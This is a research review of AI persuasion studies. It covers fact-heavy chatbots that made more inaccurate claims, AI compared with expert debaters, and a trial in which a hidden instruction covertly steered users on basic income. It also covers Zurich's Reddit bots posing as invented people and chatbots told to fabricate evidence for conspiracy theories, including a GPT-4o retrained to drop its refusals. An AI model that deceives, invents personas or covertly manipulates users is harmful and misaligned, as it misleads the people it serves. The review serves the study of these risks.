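A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers'. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

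David Rand, a senior author of the paper, told Scientific American that a chatbot that must keep producing claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making claims up. His explanation fits the finding by Kalai and colleagues that models are less reliable on obscure facts, since a long argument uses up the well-known ones. A direct test would compare the accuracy of the first and last claims in a conversation.

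Although a lower percentage of its claims were accurate, the more persuasive chatbot gave people about twice as many accurate claims, along with more than four times as many inaccurate ones. At 62 percent accuracy, its 25 claims included about 16 accurate ones and nine or ten inaccurate ones, compared with about eight and two among ten claims at 78 percent accuracy. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes Rand's warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

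To test whether false claims themselves add to persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because inaccuracy rose so little, and experiments in which chatbots deliberately promote falsehoods test the question more directly. The researchers also compared all their conditions and found that more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant. Falsehood seems to have increased along with the number of claims without making the chatbots more persuasive.

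*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of experiments by several of the same researchers, in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth therefore has no reason to stop making claims when the accurate ones run out.

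In the *Science* study, the researchers also estimated what happens when someone combines the best model, training, instruction and personalisation. Software predicted which conditions would persuade most, and the researchers measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across the whole study.

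### Against expert humans

If the number of claims matters this much, people typing their replies should struggle to be as persuasive as an AI that writes 300 words in under a second. The second set of experiments, first published in June 2026, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, researchers instructed the AIs to use facts, and the conversations covered ten British policy issues. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

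| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of the 275 laypeople, tournament winners and debaters was reliably more persuasive than the average AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater after coaching, compared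 with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from the human side. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments, and the 6.0 only with AI in their own.)

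Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked better. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers later held the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

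People who talked to the slowed AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower. They also felt less understood, by about 7 points, but rated the AI 7.5 points more humanlike. In this test, the limits that made the chatbot seem more human also made it less persuasive because they reduced how much it could say.

The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which one mattered more. The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Judging by the coaching figures, the debaters made four or five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they persuaded as well as an AI that made 12, so the best humans may still be more persuasive per claim. Another comparison weakly supports this. When the researchers compared AI and human conversations with equal numbers of claims and included the slowed AI, humans came out ahead by 1.4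 points, just short of statistical significance.

The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sums were very small and participants had only just received the money.

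In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger lasting effect than a single one.

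### Voters in three countries

A companion study by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 0 to 100 scale, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. The shift averaged about ten points among some 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. It also reached double digits among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics, perhaps because fewer of them had firm views on it. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the American effect remained after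 a month. They compare the effect with that of political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though ratings and vote choices are different measures. Factual information was again among the most effective techniques, and models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### The problem of paid attention

Participants in the British experiments were paid, and someone who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey will read more patiently than a voter scrolling on a phone. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The effects might be much smaller among people who lose nothing by ignoring a chatbot.

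Hackenburg and colleagues reply that their participants were free to leave early. In the *Science* experiments, people earned the full fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. The main results hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education. In the 2026 paper, they add that inattentive answers or attempts to please the researchers do not easily explain effects that last for months.

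They largely accept the objection's central point, though. Their *Science* paper describes getting people's attention outside surveys as a "critical bottleneck" and cites early evidence that long, fact-filled conversations are the hardest kind to bring about in real life. The 2026 paper adds that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

Their reply shows that people will continue a political conversation with a chatbot once they have started, but not that many would start one without being paid. Inattention could also change which methods work best, since a distracted reader may skip 25 claims and remember one story. Settling this requires a field test on people who have not signed up for an experiment.

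## Covert persuasion in everyday use

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as a crude example of something a company could do more quietly, by changing a chatbot's instructions so that it favours some arguments over others. That would be covert persuasion, in which people don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. Survey experiments can't show how well it would work, because researchers pay participants to discuss a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot, which more than 3,000 people used for about three months.

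### The eight-week trial

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot offered web search, voice conversations and most other features of a commercial product. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user chose the advanced setting. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

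The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

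The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening arose. When a second model flagged a remark in the last paragraph of a reply as forced, the software removed that paragraph before the user saw it.

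Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both main parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Even so, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income after five weeks. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of the chatbot's daily news digest, and a week later added suggested economic topics to the home page. All three groups got both features. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned in at least one conversation. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

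| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in attitude (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of the question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

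All the shifts in attitude are towards the side the chatbot argued. The yes-or-no version counts people who supported a $1,500 monthly payment as voting for it and everyone else as voting against it.

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from just below zero to 0.069. The effect did pass the preregistered one-sided test, which checks only whether opinion moved in the intended direction. The estimate on the yes-or-no question is even less certain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The trial is much stronger evidence that the effect was small than that it existed, because even the top of the first range is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

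### Why the effect was so small

Rare exposure seems to explain only part of the gap between the hidden instruction's effect, 0.034 standard deviations, and the 0.36 measured after an open conversation. A rough calculation (not one from the paper) assumes that the instruction affected people only through conversations that mentioned basic income. The 40 percent who never had one then contributed nothing to the average, so the effect on the other 60 percent was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is a sixth of the effect of an open conversation.

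Velez and colleagues make a stricter version of this calculation that counts only people whose chatbot argued its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. Being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. The researchers also used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which people would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views did not change more than the bottom third's.

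The remarks were probably too slight to have much effect. Each was only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else, while the arguments that worked best in the British experiments were sustained and full of facts.

Timing also exaggerates the difference between the two effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last read about basic income days or weeks before the final survey. Persuasive effects fade, as the British follow-ups found. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099. These people were not a random subset, so this result is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small, so it is not known how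 much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted.

Secrecy alone does not explain the weak result. In a pilot during the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the subject was certain to come up and the chatbot could argue at length. For half of the participants, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue that social media benefits mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The first group's attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the second. The difference was still 0.10 after three weeks but was no longer detectable after nine.

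Shopping gives a persuader the same advantage, because the customer raises the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 percent of participants reported noticing any bias.

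Concealment therefore removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over the search engine, but the remaining advantage was large. Choices between unfamiliar books are much easier to influence than political opinions, and a poor choice had little consequence for participants. Still, the two studies suggest that covert persuasion is a greater risk when people ask for a recommendation than when a chatbot has to steer them towards a subject.

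### How far the result generalises

People seldom ask chatbots for political recommendations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on Claude for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own chatbot, abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. A chatbot secretly instructed to persuade users on abortion or immigration would have had even fewer chances to do so than one instructed on basic income, and users would have held firmer opinions on those subjects.

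The trial tested only one issue, though, and a company could slant a chatbot's answers on many subjects that users already raise, without inserting anything. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give outsiders more chances to detect it, since they could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This is reasonable, but someone would have to run such checks, and the trial did not measure how persuasive a broad slant would be.

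They also tested only one deliberately mild prompt. A company could argue more forcefully, or use the kind of post-training that made some chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. The researchers expect users to notice and leave. Even the mild prompt made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and reduced their willingness to recommend it or keep using it by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But trust in the chatbot did not fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent, although the message count is weak evidence about ordinary customers because participants were paid for their conversations. It is therefore plausible but unproven that covert persuasion would lose a company customers.

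Paying participants probably produced more conversations, and so more opportunities for persuasion, than ordinary use would. But participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust compared with the years some people have used a commercial chatbot.

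A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If ten million people used such a chatbot and the one-point shift were real, about 100,000 of them would change their answer. Vargiu and Nai observe that shifts as small as those from political advertising can matter a great deal in a close race. However, the trial does not establish that the shift was greater than zero, so the estimate of 100,000 is just as uncertain. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a company that pushed everyone in the same direction would direct many of its remarks at people who already agreed.

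The wider record is consistent with a small effect. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a working technology for superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible by now, and that they are not. This argument counts against large effects more than small ones, because an outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish a covert one-point shift in opinion from changes with other causes.

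### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had earlier tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so the subject had already come up, as in the bookshop. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

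The bots manipulated readers by inventing identities to suit their arguments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The bots adopted an identity in 42.9 percent of them and claimed personal experience in 64.7 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 for the identity claims.

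The Zurich team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. A generic version received only the post. A personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. A third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the software drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best, and a researcher read it before it went up. The personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and the fine-tuned ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments.

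The team assigned posts to the three versions at random, so those versions can be compared fairly. Personal data made no detectable difference, as in the British experiments. The comparison with humans is much weaker, because people chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random. The 3 percent also covers every direct reply, including hurried ones, while the AI posted only the best of its 16 drafts. The team discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post when they disliked the replies, discarding those posts would have inflated the AI's success rate.

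The draft addresses some of these problems. The results held up when the team allowed for how quickly each reply appeared. The personalised version also did better than about 99 percent of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, so careless one-off replies cannot explain the whole gap. But regular users also choose posts on which they have something to say. The comparison is uneven too, because the AI was free to invent a new life story for each argument, which most regular users presumably don't do. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, and it is unknown whether the ones with invented experiences won more deltas.

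A delta is also a weaker measure than a change on an attitude scale. Posters give deltas publicly, in a forum where it is customary to award one for a good argument, and nobody asked them later whether they still held the new view. Some forum members questioned whether all the posters were human. The experiment does show that AI comments could win deltas regularly in a real forum. According to the draft, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments, although people may have had doubts that they did not post.

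### Consent and publication

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In a note that Retraction Watch quotes, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had approved the project.

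Critics objected most to the lack of consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University warned that members may no longer trust that they are debating with people. The forum depends on that trust, and checking individual comments could not prevent its loss. A moderator said the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and had done so before.

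The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but at first rejected the moderators' request to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action. Its chief lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Within days the university announced that the results would not be published. It told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the researchers had decided this "of their own accord" and that its ethics committee planned stricter reviews. The public outcry and the legal threat probably influenced the decision, though neither the researchers nor the university said so.

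The eight-week trial weakens the argument that such research is impossible with consent. Velez and colleagues told people that they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about or which group they were in. The warning may have made participants warier, which is a scientific drawback of asking for consent. But consent also allowed the researchers to compare randomly assigned groups and measure attitudes before and after. The Zurich team could do neither for its comparison with humans.

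### Persuasion without instructions

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) reports on 6,000 simulated conversations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. The opening questions came from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and requests for simple explanations. Five models played the assistant, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half of the conversations, the assistant had no instruction to persuade, and another model checked its replies in these for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in 99.96 percent of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 percent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

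The near-perfect score reflects how broad the definition is more than how dangerous the replies are. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 percent of replies, and almost any helpful answer that gives a reason would qualify. A long reply also has more room for a technique than a short comment. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's mind changed, and they note that a reply can contain these techniques without being persuasive.

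In conversations about mental health, the models relied less on logic, and 53.1 percent of replies contained encouragement. Encouragement may be kind, but the researchers warn that it could also reinforce harmful beliefs. Qwen3, a Chinese model, appealed to positive emotions more than the others did, while Claude Sonnet 4 cited more evidence. People who ask the same question may therefore get different kinds of persuasion from different chatbots.

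An explicit instruction to persuade changed how often replies used each technique. Invitations to reflect on the question fell from about 21 percent of replies to 3.7 percent, and selective framing became much more common. Such changes could help with the outside checks that Velez and colleagues propose, if the auditor knows how the same model normally answers. However, the instruction in this study was to be as persuasive as possible, and a hidden instruction to add one mild sentence would be much harder to detect.

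## Chatbots instructed to promote conspiracy theories

Most persuasion experiments test views on policies or candidates, where a chatbot can argue honestly for either side. Conspiracy theories allow a harder test because most of them are false. If chatbots could talk people out of false theories but not into them, truth would have an advantage, and misuse would do less damage.

### Talking people out of a theory

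Many psychologists expected evidence to have little effect on conspiracy beliefs, since people may hold them to meet needs such as a sense of control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts at debunking were too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

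On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. This is about a fifth of the initial belief. When the researchers asked the first group again after ten days and after two months, they found no detectable rebound. In the British *Science* experiments, by contrast, less than half of the effect remained after a month. Belief fell by almost 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to them. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker reviewed claims made by the chatbot and rated 99.2 percent of them true and none false.

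In 2026 the journal *Science* formally warned readers about errors in the published data, as Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and the effect is still about 20 percent and present after two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so they may be slightly off. The finding itself looks secure. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments.

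In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that debunking by a chatbot also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human.

Debunking is harder just after an event, when few facts are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Chatbots lowered belief in theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points, compared with an unrelated conversation. They also did better than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more often urged caution about what was still unknown. The effects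 were smaller than in the earlier 2024 experiments, which suggests that debunking works better when there are more facts to use, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Talking people into one

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on whether chatbots can raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers randomly assigned only those with ratings between 25 and 75 to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that some information might be inaccurate.

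The instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every experiment except the third, where they told it to argue only with accurate claims. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse harmful requests. The second and third used the standard GPT-4o. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards, and the table below includes three of these models.

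| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
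| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

A model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false. By the same method, 91 percent of the participants' theories counted as false.

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, and the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97 percent of conversations. Among the newer models, Claude changed people's beliefs more when promoting a theory, while Gemini changed them more when debunking one, so neither direction had a consistent advantage. A higher rate of false claims also did not mean more persuasion, as Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's but raised belief less.

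None of the experiments had a comparison group that discussed something else. Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbot's instructions clearly caused the gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment. It is less certain how much of the gap came from promoting and how much from debunking. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, for instance, the promoting effect would be 15.6 points and the debunking effect 10.1. The error is probably small, since belief hardly changed in the comparison groups of earlier studies.

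People who are unsure may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. Each question had a single correct answer. Arguing for that answer made the chatbot more persuasive only when the student was already very confident in an answer. Costello and colleagues excluded confident people, so their results can't rule out a similar advantage for the truth among firm believers or sceptics.

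Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that is always wrong. Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation did learn this, following a consistently wrong chatbot 21 percent of the time and a consistently right one 67 percent. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded students 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent, which the researchers treat as no real difference. People discussing a conspiracy theory with a chatbot seldom get such feedback.

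### How people rated the chatbot, and what corrected them

In the first experiment, participants thought better of the chatbot that promoted their theory. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it had given them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, but no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. (One pooled analysis in the paper gives the better ratings to the debunking chatbot, which conflicts with the results of the first two experiments and with the abstract.)

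Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgment while the promoting one confirmed it. A company or propagandist might therefore mislead people this way without losing their goodwill. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

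Before participants left, the researchers told everyone who had talked to the chatbot promoting conspiracy theories that it might have used false information. A new chatbot then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after talking to GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

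The correction came within minutes and combined an admission of deception with a rebuttal of each claim, neither of which a real deceiver would provide. The result shows that people had not become attached to the new belief, but not whether a fact-check from a stranger a week later would work as well.

### Large changes and public posts

The average effects were similar, but debunking more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent in the promoting group. Promotion mostly persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon their belief. The fourth experiment had a similar result. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since the average starting belief in the first experiment was 55, which left more room to fall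 than to rise.

The difference was bigger in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Costello and colleagues counted a rating above 50 as willingness to share. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

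Promotion had little effect on whether participants would post in support of a conspiracy theory, even when it changed their beliefs. The share who would do so rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude and by 8.5 with Grok, but both increases could be due to chance. There was no detectable change with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did.

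The researchers think people are more careful in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, debunking affected posts more than promotion did, even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could therefore prevail online even if both kinds of chatbot competed there. This is encouraging where ordinary believers spread the theories, but a propagandist can post AI-written text without converting anyone first. The posts were also hypothetical, though earlier research found that what people say they would share is a useful guide to what they do share.

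### An accuracy instruction and a model that refused

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. They also removed its permission to invent evidence. When it argued for a theory, false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before.

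The instruction reduced GPT-4o's effect on belief in two ways. In 14.8 percent of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. It often started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had 64 percent of the effect it had without the instruction, or roughly 7.6 points. On that rough calculation (which is not from the paper), weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, and the conversations in which it did not argue for the theory account for the rest.

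The second and third experiments recruited participants separately, so this comparison between them is not randomized. Participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average. But age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, and a difference in participants would not easily explain why promotion became so much less effective while debunking did not.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved this way without an accuracy instruction. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, openly refused in 15.6 percent and complied in 21.4 percent. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it, and only 3.6 percent of the model's claims were false. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had almost always complied, so a developer can evidently build a capable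 model that resists such instructions. However, the results for Claude, Gemini and Grok show that ordinary safeguards do not guarantee this resistance.

The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to mislead. Commercial chatbots normally have no such instruction, and *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular ones mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

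A person who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, can avoid both restraints. The accuracy rule was a passage in the system prompt, so they can leave it out. The tendency to refuse is built into the model itself, but they can remove it with further training, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o for the first experiment, or choose a model that already complies. A company that hosts its own model can watch for such use and close the account, but a developer can't do either once someone has downloaded the model.

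### Misleading with true facts

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do this by stressing suspicious details, leaving out context or combining true facts to imply something untrue. Researchers call this paltering. American University's *Insights and Impact* gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Millions of people saw the story, but the vaccine probably did not cause the death.

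To see how much the persuasive effect depended on falsehoods, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of promoting conversations in which the chatbot's claims were most accurate. Belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, close to the averages for all promoting conversations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments did not randomize accuracy. A theory with some factual support may be easier both to defend accurately and to believe.

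In a more controlled test, *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts that favoured an institution's goal, such as enrolling more students, and three that counted against it. Each model used the same facts to write one neutral summary and one for the institution. Without being told to mislead, the models tended to put the favourable facts first in the institution's summary and choose wording that helped it, though they rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts. For instance, a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

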